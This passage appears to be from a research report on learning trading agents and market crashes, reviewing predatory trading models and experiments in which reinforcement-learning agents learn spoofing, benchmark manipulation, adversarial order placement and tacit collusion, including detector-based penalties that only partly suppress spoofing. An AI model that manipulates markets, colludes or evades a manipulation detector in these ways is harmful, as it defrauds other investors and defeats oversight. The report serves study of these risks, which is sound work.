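If each round of selling causes a fall 80% as large as the one that forced it, the total fall is 5%. If each round causes a fall at least as large as the last, the spiral continues until the fund has nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

Lenders can make forced sales larger. A lender that accepts bonds as security lends a little less than they are worth, and the borrower has to fund the difference, called the margin or haircut. The bond fund's lender applied a 10% haircut, so a 3% fall forced the fund to sell £27 million of bonds. If the lender also raises the haircut to 12.5%, the fund has to sell £41 million. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that lenders may do this to protect themselves when they can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or because buyers were scarce, since the asset looks more volatile either way. Long-Term Capital Management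 had estimated that in severe stress, haircuts on top-rated commercial mortgages would rise from 2% to 10%. A firm with £10 million could hold £500 million of them at a 2% haircut and £100 million at 10%.

The two spirals together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the model, a small loss can push the market past the point where traders can no longer fund the positions that kept it liquid, and the price then drops suddenly.

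A spiral makes *F* larger because the rival's first forced sale leads to more. But a predatory agent that has sold borrowed bonds has to post margin too, so when haircuts rise everywhere, it may have to buy the bonds back early.

### Why dealers may hold back

In *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan started from the observation that severe illiquidity is rare. Earlier researchers had counted only 14 months of it in American share markets between 1962 and 1999. Carlin and colleagues suggested that large traders usually cooperate with distressed firms, even when preying on them would be profitable, because they expect to need the same help themselves.

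In one model, a trade has a permanent effect on the price and a temporary one that depends on the speed of trading. When a distressed trader has to sell, a predator races to sell first and then buys back. The race costs both traders money, so the predator gains only between half and four-fifths of what the distressed trader loses. If each trader is sometimes in distress, both do better over time by not preying on each other.

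A trader holds back as long as the future favours are worth more than the profit from preying today. That profit grows with the square of the size of the forced sale, so a sale twice as large offers four times the profit. When a sale exceeds a certain size, the traders prey on each other, then go back to cooperating. If the sizes follow a normal distribution and the incentive to cooperate is only just strong enough, this threshold is 1.37 standard deviations, and about 17% of forced sales would exceed it. With a stronger incentive, the threshold is higher and predation is rarer.

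Carlin and colleagues also found that traders who meet in several markets can cooperate more easily, because each has more to lose. But a large enough shock makes them stop cooperating in all those markets at once. Cooperation also requires the traders to need help about equally often. If forced sales are rare, the less vulnerable trader must face them at least half as often as the other, and in some markets four-fifths as often. A firm with no debt and no clients who can withdraw their money would therefore have little reason to cooperate.

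The model assumes that everyone knows who is selling and who preyed on whom. This is plausible among a few bond dealers who deal with each other every day, but less so on an exchange where orders are anonymous. Autonomous agents might also hold back less than human dealers. If each training run covers a single forced sale and ends when the agent closes its position, the reward leaves out future favours. The agent would learn to prey whenever it was profitable, whatever the size of the sale. An agent trained on many forced sales with the same rivals could learn to cooperate, but it would need a discount factor close to 1 and some way to recognise those rivals.

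### Predictable trades in shares

Outsiders can predict many share trades from published rules. Index funds have to buy a company when it joins their index and sell it when it leaves. Since 1989, Standard & Poor's has announced changes to its indices about a week in advance, and index funds prefer to trade close to the official date so that their returns match the index. Anyone who knows roughly how much money follows the index can estimate how many shares the funds will need. Some funds try to make their trades harder to predict. When one of Vanguard's emerging-market funds switched to a different index, the company kept the exact timing of its trades secret to protect investors from people trading ahead of it.

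Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of an asset's daily return, follow an even more mechanical rule. A fund that promises twice the return and has £1 billion of assets needs £2 billion of exposure to shares. If shares fall by 5%, it loses £100 million. It now has £900 million of assets and £1.9 billion of exposure, but should have £1.8 billion, so it must sell £100 million before the next day. In general, a fund with assets E that promises L times the daily return *r* has to trade

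L(L − 1) × E × r

The fund buys if the result is positive and sells if it is negative. Funds that bet on a fall have a negative L, but L(L − 1) is still positive, so they also buy after a rise and sell after a fall. A fund with L = −3 trades 12 × E × *r*, compared with 6 × E × *r* for a fund with L = 3.

The 200 largest leveraged funds had about $487 billion of market exposure in late September 2026, according to figures from the firm Baird Strategas in Lebanon24's *بعد 39 عاماً على الإثنين الأسود* (2026). If all of them promised twice the daily return, a 1% fall in everything they held would require about $4.9 billion of selling. The actual figure could be lower because money flowing into and out of these funds can reduce how much they need to trade, according to Federal Reserve research mentioned in the same article.

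A large enough price move can force some of these products to trade before the end of the day. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Big Rebound Hammers Leveraged Funds Betting on a Fall* reported that Leverage Shares paused one such product in November 2026, when Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 37% in a day. The product bet on a fall at three times the daily return, and Leverage Shares reset its exposure after about 15 minutes. A product like this with £100 million of assets is short £300 million of shares. If it resets after a 25% rise, it has £25 million left and a short position of £375 million, so it has to buy back £300 million of shares. The bank on the other side may do the buying, because these products mostly use derivatives. An agent that knows the reset level could buy shortly before the price reaches it.

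Loss limits are harder to see, because funds keep them private and orders on an exchange don't carry a name. An agent can look for clues in how a fund trades. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, and the first few may reveal what the investor plans to do next, according to *do high frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure*. But a fund selling because it hit a limit can look much like one that has changed its mind about the company. An agent that mistakes a change of mind for a forced sale could buy back from informed sellers at a profit, or find that the selling stops and the price rebounds.

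### Predictable trades in bonds

Hedge funds often buy government bonds with money borrowed through repo, in which the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. Many of these loans last only a day, so the lender can raise the haircut (lend less against the same bond) or refuse to renew almost immediately.

One common use of repo is the futures-basis trade. A fund buys a government bond and sells a futures contract on it, expecting the two prices to converge. The gap between them is tiny, so the trade is only worthwhile with a lot of borrowed money. At a 2% haircut, £2 million of the fund's own money supports £100 million of bonds. If the haircut rises to 4%, the fund must find another £2 million or sell half the bonds and buy back half the futures. The fund has hedged against interest-rate changes, but it still loses money if the gap widens. A predator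 would therefore sell the bonds and buy the futures before the fund does, which would widen the gap.

Pension funds can also become forced sellers. When interest rates fall, the pensions they have promised become more expensive to provide, so many hedge by holding long-dated government bonds, bought partly with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own and £300 million of bonds whose price falls by about 15% when yields rise by one percentage point. If yields rise that much, the fund loses £45 million and holds £255 million of bonds against £55 million of its own money. To bring its bond holdings back to three times its own money, it has to sell £90 million of bonds unless its sponsor or other investments can provide cash. Other pension funds with similar hedges will be selling the same bonds.

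Outsiders can see the rise in yields and guess that pension funds are under pressure, but they usually can't see how much spare cash each fund has. Regulators and exchanges publish some totals, such as how many futures different groups of traders hold, but these are out of date by the time they appear and don't identify individual firms. An agent that relied on these totals might correctly expect forced selling but be wrong about which day it would happen.

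Lenders and dealers know much more. A repo lender knows which bonds it has financed and sets the haircut. Dealers see large orders directly. Carlin and colleagues give the example of a rarely traded corporate bond, where a few dealers who know one another's habits soon notice if one of them has a large amount to sell. Hedge funds spread their business across several banks partly so that no single bank knows their whole position. Banks have legal and contractual duties to protect clients' information, so a bank's trading agent shouldn't have access to what its lending desk knows.

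The easiest trades to predict are therefore not necessarily the best to exploit. Hundreds of firms can work out what a leveraged share fund will do at the close, so they compete to take the other side, and the price may hardly overshoot. But only a few banks may know that a bond fund is about to miss a margin call. If one of them trades on that knowledge, the fund faces something close to the most damaging case in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a single predator.

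## Experiments in which one learning agent discovers manipulation

Unlike a human trader, who can plan a manipulative trade in advance, a reinforcement learning agent has to come across one in training. What it learns therefore depends on how its training market responds to its orders.

Developers usually test trading software on a replay of past prices. Suppose the recorded price of a share falls from £100 to £97 in an afternoon. An agent that sells 1,000 borrowed shares at the start and buys them back at the end earns £3,000. If it sells a million, it earns £3 million, because the recorded price doesn't react. From many replays, an agent can learn to hold positions that gain from turbulence and to recognise the conditions that tend to come before it. But because its orders don't affect the recorded prices, it doesn't learn to cause turbulence or to avoid causing it. Unless the designers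 charge it a realistic cost for large orders, it learns to trade as much as its limits permit, and in a live market those orders could move the price a long way.

Hudson River Trading, an American trading firm, describes building a simulator from historical market data to train an agent that decides when to buy. Such a simulator can be more realistic than a plain replay because it can let the agent use up the orders waiting in the recorded order book, which makes large orders more expensive. But it can't show how the people who placed those orders would have reacted, so an agent can't learn from it how to provoke them.

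### One search, with and without a reaction

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, trained an AI trader both in a simulated market that reacted to its trades and on fixed prices. The simulated market had one stock, with a fundamental value of 10,000, and 900 scripted traders who took turns placing orders for one share. Each forecast the price from its gap to fundamental value, its recent trend and random noise. After every ten orders, the AI trader could buy one share, sell one or do nothing, and it had 800 turns. Its reward was its profit, with leftover shares valued at 10,000 each so that it couldn't earn a false profit by pushing up the price of shares it still held.

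Mizuta used a genetic algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions for an AI trader and ran each list in a simulated market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists and made new ones by splicing them together and changing some actions at random. After 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated markets, the best list began with heavy buying. This raised the price, which kept rising after the AI trader slowed its purchases because the other traders' forecasts were partly based on the trend. The AI trader then sold at the higher prices. Mizuta calls this market manipulation and notes that it made the price swings larger.

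Mizuta also ran the search with prices fixed at what they would have been without the AI trader. In the best list from this search, the AI trader mostly bought shares while they were below their fundamental value, which is ordinary value investing.

The comparison is convincing about replays, but the reactive market made manipulation very easy. Each scripted trader gave the trend a random weight of up to 100 and the gap to fundamental value a weight of up to 1. If the price is 1% too high but has recently risen by 0.1%, the rise pushes the forecast of a trader with average weights up ten times as hard as the overvaluation pushes it down, so almost no trader in this market behaves like Val.

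The search also had an advantage that no real trader has, because every run used the same random numbers and the other traders would behave identically if the AI trader did. The algorithm was fitting a fixed list of 800 trades to one particular session, and that list would be useless in any other. Mizuta ran the whole search only once, arguing that one success was enough to show that such a discovery is possible.

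### How a misleading order acquires value

A trader who spoofs places orders they intend to cancel, so that other traders misread supply or demand. For example, a trader who wants to sell might place large buy orders, wait for others to raise their bids, sell to them and then cancel the large orders. Placing the large orders earns nothing by itself, so a learning agent needs some way to connect that step with the profit that follows.

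Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, does this with a table. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the table holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. After each action, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

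Suppose a misleading order earns 0 and the sale that follows earns 5. With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the table changes as follows:

| Pass | Value of the misleading order | Value of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4.375 |

On the first pass, the misleading order gains no value because the agent hasn't yet learned that the sale is profitable. On the second, it gains half of 0.9 × 2.5, or 1.125, so it would overtake an honest trade worth 1 available at the same moment. Its value eventually approaches 4.5.

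The calculation treats misleading and honest orders the same way. But the agent has to try the misleading order again after a first attempt that seemed worthless. Designers make agents choose some actions at random for this reason, and an agent that explored too little would settle for the honest trade.

### A shortcut on a grid

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), the earliest of these studies, represents a trader's progress in a rising market as moves across a grid of six cells. The trader moved between cells through honest purchases and sales, but one cell was blocked because nobody would take the other side of the trade. The trader could also choose actions already labelled as manipulative, which shifted the block elsewhere, so it didn't have to discover manipulation itself. It lost 1 point for most moves and gained 1 for reaching the goal. From one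 starting cell, an honest trader needed four moves to reach the goal and a spoofer needed two.

The computer calculated the best plan from a complete description of the grid, and spoofing was among the best actions in most cells. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of manipulative actions to 4.53, as a fine might, only honest actions remained among the best. Making the manipulation unreliable was less effective, because it was among the best actions in some cells even when it shifted the block only one time in ten.

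They also simulated three strategies on American share indices over 92-day periods of rising prices. Spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and holding the investments 5.83%. The gap between the first two is small relative to their standard deviations of about 6 percentage points. They acknowledge that manipulation might not be the best choice on other grids. The grid shows how a fine can change whether manipulation is the best choice, but the modellers built the shortcut into it.

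### Spoofing from ordinary actions

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave the agent a harder task. The market was an open-source simulation of a share exchange with 1,010 scripted traders. Of these, 500 traded more or less at random and 500 traded on their own estimates of value. The other ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book, which made them possible victims of spoofing.

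The agent learned by Q-learning from seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had unfilled orders. It had six possible actions:

- buy immediately
- offer to buy slightly below the market price
- sell everything
- cancel its unfilled orders
- replace them at a new price
- do nothing

The agent's reward was its profit or loss on each sale, minus a small cost for every message it sent to the exchange. None of the actions is improper by itself, but an offer to buy becomes misleading when the agent already holds shares and makes the offer only to raise the price at which it can sell them.

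Byrd first trained a version of the agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, and it made about $400 a day. With all six actions, and offers of 1,500 shares, the agent made about $121,000 a day. Byrd had separately trained a neural network to recognise spoofing, with scores from 0 to 1. The unrestricted agent's average score was 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a spoofing strategy that Byrd had written by hand and zero for honest strategies.

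Larger offers did more damage but earned the agent less. With offers of 2,500 shares, the agent's profit fell to about $62,000 a day, while nine of the ten order-book traders lost an average of $757,000 each. The tenth, which was closest to the exchange, lost $215,000. Together they lost about $7 million a day, of which the agent collected less than 1%. The random and value traders received nearly all the rest, because the misled traders were dealing with them at bad prices. A supervisor who looked only at the agent's profit would badly underestimate the disruption.

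Unlike the grid, this experiment required the agent to build a manipulative sequence from ordinary actions. But Byrd had already tested the hand-written spoofer and confirmed that the sequence was profitable. The order-book traders never learned that the large orders kept disappearing, and they kept trading after losses that would have put a real firm out of business. The agent's messages also reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the traders' took at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long.

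### Training the behaviour away

Byrd then tried to keep the agent profitable while discouraging it from spoofing. The spoofing detector had learned from 2.6 million sequences of twenty orders and cancellations, about 3% of them from the hand-written spoofer. In this market, it made 37 errors in about 520,000 sequences it had not seen in training.

In one method, the agent received only part of its profit when its recent orders looked like spoofing:

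adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counted as $100. The second method changed how the agent chose its next action. The software added each possible action to the agent's recent history, used the detector to score the result, and made high-scoring actions less likely.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Average daily loss of the nine slower order-book traders | Detector score |
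|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions only | $405 | $1,776 | 0.000 |
| Hand-written spoofer | $48,627 | $158,853 | 0.842 |
| All six actions | $61,764 | $756,587 | 0.755 |
| All six, adjusted reward | $19,987 | $86,130 | 0.072 |
| All six, adjusted choice | $21,871 | $83,964 | 0.043 |

Either method cost the agent about two-thirds of its profit. Byrd concluded that the agent remained profitable without learning to spoof.

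The table doesn't show whether the correction stopped all the manipulation. The corrected agents still earned about fifty times as much as the agent with three actions, and each of the nine slower traders still lost nearly fifty times as much. Some of that profit may have come from legitimate use of the extra actions, but the agents may also have kept some spoofing or found a way to mislead the slower traders that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd defined spoofing for this purpose as a high score from the detector, which had learned from variations on a single strategy, and acknowledged that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

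The adjusted reward also deters spoofing only if the detector is almost certain. If the agent could earn $61,764 by spoofing with a score of 0.755, that would still count as about $15,000, far more than the $405 it could earn honestly with three actions. The score would have to exceed 0.99 to make honest trading more attractive. A detector can reach that score after many thousands of examples of the same spoofer, but this would be much harder in a real market, where investigators disagree about which sequences were manipulative.

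### Would real order books reward it?

Byrd programmed the scripted traders to follow the order book. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) examined whether real traders on Nasdaq, an American exchange, behave similarly, using April 2023 data on six large companies' shares. They called the book buy-heavy when, at the best prices, buyers were bidding for more than twice as many shares as sellers were offering, and sell-heavy in the opposite case.

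A waiting sell order was more likely to trade when the order book was buy-heavy. For Cisco shares, the chance that a sell order would trade within half a second was 0.6% in a balanced book and 2% in a buy-heavy one. For Apple shares, the chance of trading within five seconds rose from 48% to 58%. A trader who could make the book look buy-heavy might therefore sell sooner.

Cartea and colleagues then modelled a dealer whose software earns the gap between buying and selling prices but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its holding. At each step, the software can place an ordinary order or a large one, trade immediately, or do nothing. Spoofing in this model is a large order to buy followed by an order to sell, or the reverse. The researchers worked out the best strategy mathematically instead of training an agent, so the result applies to any algorithm that finds that strategy.

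They proved that the best strategy includes spoofing at some size of holding penalty if two conditions hold. When the book is buy-heavy, a sell order must be more likely to trade than a buy order, and when it is sell-heavy, a buy order must be more likely to trade. All six shares met both conditions, whether the software acted every half-second, every second or every five seconds. Spoofing is more attractive to a dealer who doesn't mind holding shares, because the misleading order might trade by accident. It becomes less attractive as the gap between buying and selling prices narrows.

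Sometimes the software even benefits from having its misleading order filled. With Amazon shares and five-second steps, spoofing was worthwhile only in this case. The software bought through its large order, then used the imbalance that order had created to resell quickly. American law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel the order, so that definition fits this behaviour poorly.

Cartea and colleagues correctly say that they gave the software no spoofing action, but they gave it something close to one. In their model, a large order expires automatically, and at most one share of it can trade. It has the same immediate payoff as an ordinary order, so its only distinct use is to make the order book lopsided. Removing large orders would remove spoofing from the model.

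The proof also assumes at first that a large order always tilts the book by the next step. Without this assumption, the conditions still held for most of the shares if the order worked between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on the share, but Cisco and Intel required between 80% and 96%. The Nasdaq data can't establish how often a large order would work, because they mostly record books that became buy-heavy through ordinary trading. A seller finds a buyer sooner when many investors really want to buy, but a single large order might fool fewer people. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this problem by using neural networks to estimate how easily large orders could mislead traders in a particular market.

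### An agent with a second position

A trader can manipulate a market without misleading anyone. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) studied a trader with outside contracts tied to a benchmark, a published figure used to calculate payments on other contracts. The benchmark in their simulated market was based on the prices of completed trades, so the trader could move it by trading and profit on those contracts. Kumar and Seppi analysed the same incentive for cash-settled futures.

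The other traders followed simple, partly random rules and had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator used either a similarly simple strategy or one generated by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. It gained less from its trades in the market but more than made up for this through its outside contracts. The traders in the market, as a group, gained less from trading with one another. Anyone outside the market who held the opposite contracts would have lost.

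The result depends on an outside contract that the experimenters gave the agent and on other traders not pushing the price back, whereas Byrd's depends on gullible traders. This design is the easiest of these to adapt to the Bank of England's concern, because an experimenter could replace the outside contract with a variance swap.

### A market made of a formula

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (July 2026), Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo trained an agent in a market with no other traders. Each order moved the price permanently, in proportion to the order's size raised to the power 0.1, so an order twenty times as large moved the price only 1.35 times as far. As in the earlier square-root example, this rewards buying in small orders and selling in a large one. The agent also paid a temporary cost that grew with the size of each order, which kept it from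 trading without limit.

The agent observed only the time, the price and how many shares it held. It had to finish each 21-step run with no shares. After 500 practice runs, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. Huberman and Stanzl proved that this kind of trade must exist when permanent price impact isn't linear.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the agent with a more traditional method, in which software is given the form of the price rule, estimates its parameters from sample orders and calculates the best trade. They tested both at three levels of volatility. At the middle level, the agent made a small but statistically significant average profit. The traditional method lost money with 500 sample orders and made less than the agent even with 5,000. At the lowest level, the traditional method with 5,000 sample orders did better than the agent.

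The highest level was the realistic one, based on Microsoft's share price. At that level, neither method produced a reliable profit, and neither did the two best strategies the researchers could calculate with full knowledge of the price rule, at least over 1,000 test runs. The opportunity still existed, but random price moves hid it. If the agent's true average profit was the same as at the lower levels, distinguishing it from luck would have taken about 30,000 runs.

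The reward formula makes it harder to tell how much the agent discovered. As printed, it credits the agent with the value of the shares it buys at each step, instead of charging it for them. This encourages steady buying regardless of the effect on the price, and the rule against finishing with shares forces the agent to sell at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first. In this market, a series of small trades followed by one large reversal is profitable whether the agent starts by buying or selling, so the reward may have steered it into a pattern that happened to make money.

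They don't argue that reinforcement learning creates manipulation where the market offers no opportunity for it. But a firm that trains agents in a simulator with a faulty price-impact formula runs the risk described earlier. This agent settled on a manipulative trade after only 500 practice runs.

### Volatility as a by-product

None of these agents earned more because prices became more volatile. Tsaknaki and colleagues set volatility themselves, and the agent couldn't change it. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, the share's value moves up or down at random regardless of what the software does. The benchmark manipulator gained from moving a price in one direction. Mizuta's AI trader did make price swings larger, but only as a side effect of trading to sell at a higher price than it had paid. The experiments are good evidence that a learning agent can find a profitable way to influence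 others in a market where one exists, but not that it would learn to seek out volatility.

It is also unclear whether the results would hold against more capable opponents. Traders who lost $757,000 a day by following the order book would stop following it, and a few well-funded value traders could have ended the rise in Mizuta's market. Later work has not necessarily made the opponents harder to fool. For example, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) gives the agent a new tool, a language model that can post to a social media feed the other traders watch.

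But a real fund at its borrowing limit does resemble these scripted traders, because it has to sell regardless of what it has learned about its rivals. None of the simulated markets included such a fund, so no agent could learn to trigger a forced sale.

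## Experiments in which learning agents face each other

Byrd's order-book traders never changed their rule, even though they lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. If the victims can learn too, a trick stops working once they see through it, and the agent has to notice this. Suppose a trick earns 5 each time and an honest trade earns 1, until the rival learns to ignore the trick and it earns nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, each failure halves the agent's estimate of the trick's value, from 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, then about 0.6. The estimate is now below 1, so the agent returns to honest trading after three failures. With a learning rate of 0.01, it returns after about 160 failures.

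Learning rivals also make the market harder to learn from, because each agent's experiments change the prices the others see. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used deep reinforcement learning to train investors in a simulated market where orders moved the price. They tested whether the agents could use public signals, infer hidden demand from prices and allow for their own price impact. The agents behaved broadly like an ideal investor who fully understood the market, but fell short of that ideal when many of them traded. Inferring hidden demand matters most for exploiting rivals, because a predator needs to do it to find a rival who has to sell.

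A rival that relies on a trained model may also have a weakness that its owners don't know about.

### Fooling a rival's forecast

Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices could flip a trading signal. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this in which the attacker changes the data by placing orders. The researchers trained models to predict whether a share price would rise, fall or stay roughly the same over the next ten seconds, using Nasdaq data on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019.

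Every hundredth of a second, each model received the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares waiting at each. This average can move without a trade. If buyers are waiting for 1,000 shares at £9.99 and sellers are offering 1,000 at £10.01, the average is £10. A new order to buy 100 shares at £9.90 lowers the average by about half a penny, even though demand has gone up. The order is unlikely to trade because it is far below the best buying price.

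One forecast used a minute of data, or 6,000 of these averages. If they all count equally and an attacker nudges each one in the direction that lowers the forecast, the total effect is 6,000 times that of a single nudge. Nudges in random directions mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically only about 77 times that of a single nudge (the square root of 6,000). A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

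Goldblum and colleagues attacked a linear model, a standard neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory of it. Before the attack, the models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This advantage is small, but profitable forecasting models typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

| Share and model | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Average value of orders placed |
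|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, standard network | 36.6% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, standard network | 35.7% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

The results for General Electric were similar to those for Ford. For both companies, the attacker's orders made up less than 1% of the shares waiting in the order book. The attacker needed enough money to cover its orders but lost less than $1 on average, because few of the orders traded and prices rose about as often as they fell. Random orders worth more than $2 million did far less damage. Nvidia was difficult to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much, so the attacker could change the average only in coarse steps.

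These attacks relied on knowledge that no real trader has. The attacker knew every detail of the model and could see the whole minute of data before placing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic version. They used past data to design one fixed sequence of orders that would push forecasts in a chosen direction, then applied it to data from later days. A sequence designed on the standard network changed 36% of that network's correct Ford forecasts to the chosen one. It also worked on 40% of the LSTM's correct forecasts and 12% of the linear model's, although the attacker hadn't used either model to design it. (These percentages exclude forecasts that already matched the chosen one.)

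So an attacker can fool a model without knowing its internal weights. But the substitute models in this test used the same type of input and ten-second horizon as their targets, and a real attacker would have to guess both.

Goldblum and colleagues also didn't test whether the attacker could make money from the victim's mistakes. They used recorded order books, so nobody responded to the attacker's orders. For the attacker to profit, the wrong forecast would have to make the victim trade enough to move the price, and the attacker would have to open and close a position before the price recovered. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes another attack on forecasting models, in which a single small disturbance can fool several models on data it wasn't designed for. However, the attacker has to tamper with the data feed, which requires hacking.

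### Training the victim

A firm can prepare its software for hostile conditions by training it against an adversary. In one method for market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell), a second agent chooses the market conditions that will cost the market maker most, while the market maker learns to set prices that work well even under those conditions. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) makes this more realistic by having orders arrive in clusters and letting trades move the price. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) reviews an earlier variant in which the adversary shifts the market maker's quotes directly. The market maker trained this way took less risk with its holdings and made more money than one trained without an adversary.

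The adversary in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) can harm other agents without trading, by setting the market's volatility within limits. The same experiment includes an agent whose reward rises when a competing market maker does badly. Its designers built in that incentive, whereas the Bank of England was worried about agents rewarded only for profit that learn to increase it by harming others. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) is closer to that concern, because it studies how a market maker trained by reinforcement learning can profit from another trader's large order that has been split into smaller ones. The trader's obvious defence is to make the size and timing of its orders less regular.

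Learning protects some victims better than others. A forecasting model can learn to give less weight to orders far from the best price, though it then misses some real information. A leveraged fund can learn to borrow less, but it then earns less in every calm month, and its competitors may not reduce their own borrowing.

### Earning more by trading less

Rival agents that learn may also compete less aggressively. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies informed speculators, who know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does. Each wants to buy when the asset is cheap, but every purchase raises the price for the others.

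Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at £100 is worth £101, and every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by £0.10. Their possible results are:

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 each | £100.67 | £11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 25,000 each | £100.50 | £12,500 each |
| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 25,000 and 37,500 | £100.63 | £9,375 and £14,063 |

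The two agents do better if both hold back, but each would do better still by buying more while the other holds back. Theory therefore predicts that, without an agreement, they will compete if they trade only once.

Each period of the experiment had a new asset, such as an option about to expire, which paid out at the end of the period. The baseline had two speculators, both using Q-learning. Each speculator knew the asset's value and the previous period's price and value, but never saw the other's orders. Each could choose from 15 order sizes. A market maker set the price, using a rule it kept re-estimating from past data. Noise traders placed random orders, and another group of investors ignored news and bought whenever the price was below its long-run average.

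Dou and colleagues measured how far the agents moved from competition towards the profit of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading and many investors who ignored news, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example above, that would be roughly £12,150 each. The percentage is small because even a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors.

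### Two ways of holding back

When there was little noise, the agents used a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the previous price had moved only moderately with the asset's value. If the price had moved further, a sign that someone had traded heavily, both agents traded heavily in the next period.

Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained agent to trade more heavily for a single period. That agent made a larger profit at the other's expense. In the next period, both traded heavily and earned less than usual. They then largely returned to trading cautiously. In a separate test, very small price disturbances caused no reaction on average, while larger ones all caused reactions of similar strength. When the researchers stopped the agents from seeing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the agents relied on that price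 to keep their trading cautious.

The agents didn't have to reason about each other to learn this. Early in training, when both often traded at random, heavy trading looked profitable. As they experimented less, both kept trading heavily, and their estimates of its value fell. Through occasional experiments, they then found that caution earned more after a moderate price move. Once both agents were cautious, the price kept moving moderately, so they stayed cautious.

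This strategy fails when there is a lot of noise, because the agents can infer little from the price about each other's trades. Profits were still above the competitive level, because the agents had learned to avoid heavy trades after bad luck. Suppose a heavy trade earns 10 on average, but random orders make the result either −90 or 110, while a cautious trade reliably earns 8. With a learning rate of 0.5, one bad result lowers the estimated value of heavy trading from 10 to −40. The agent switches to cautious trades and rarely tries a heavy one again, so the estimate is rarely corrected. A good result raises the estimate to 60, but the agent then keeps trading heavily until later results bring it down. Estimates that are too low therefore last much longer than those that are too high. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

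In this case, when one agent was forced to trade heavily, the other did not react. The agents' caution is a weakness, because a rival willing to trade more could take profit from them without retaliation.

Extra profits were highest when noise was very low or very high. With low noise, they shrank as the number of speculators rose from four to nine, and they depended on the agents valuing future profit. The weight agents gave to future profit, called the discount factor, made little difference when noise was high. When few investors ignored news, only the over-cautious route appeared, whatever the noise level.

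Both routes made prices less informative about what assets were worth, kept them further from fair value, and reduced liquidity. In the low-noise baseline, each speculator earned about 54 per period in the model's units, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. With high noise, the speculators earned about the same, but noise traders bore about 20 of the loss.

### What this has to do with crashes

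This experiment matters for the Bank of England's concern because each agent, using only prices, asset values and its own profits, learned a policy that was profitable only in combination with the other's. Agents could learn similar policies in predatory trading. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, competition between predators limits the damage because each rushes to buy back before the others. Agents that had learned not to rush would behave more like a single predator, and the price would fall further.

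But Dou and colleagues didn't test that, and their results aren't evidence that agents cause crashes. The speculators profit by moving the price less. In the example, good news worth £1 raises the price by 67p if they compete and 50p if they hold back. Each asset lasts for only one period, so there is no time for a bubble or a spiral of selling, and nobody trades with borrowed money. Lower liquidity could make a real market more fragile, but in this experiment the damage is mostly gradual, as other investors get worse prices.

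### Long training, familiar partners and simple algorithms

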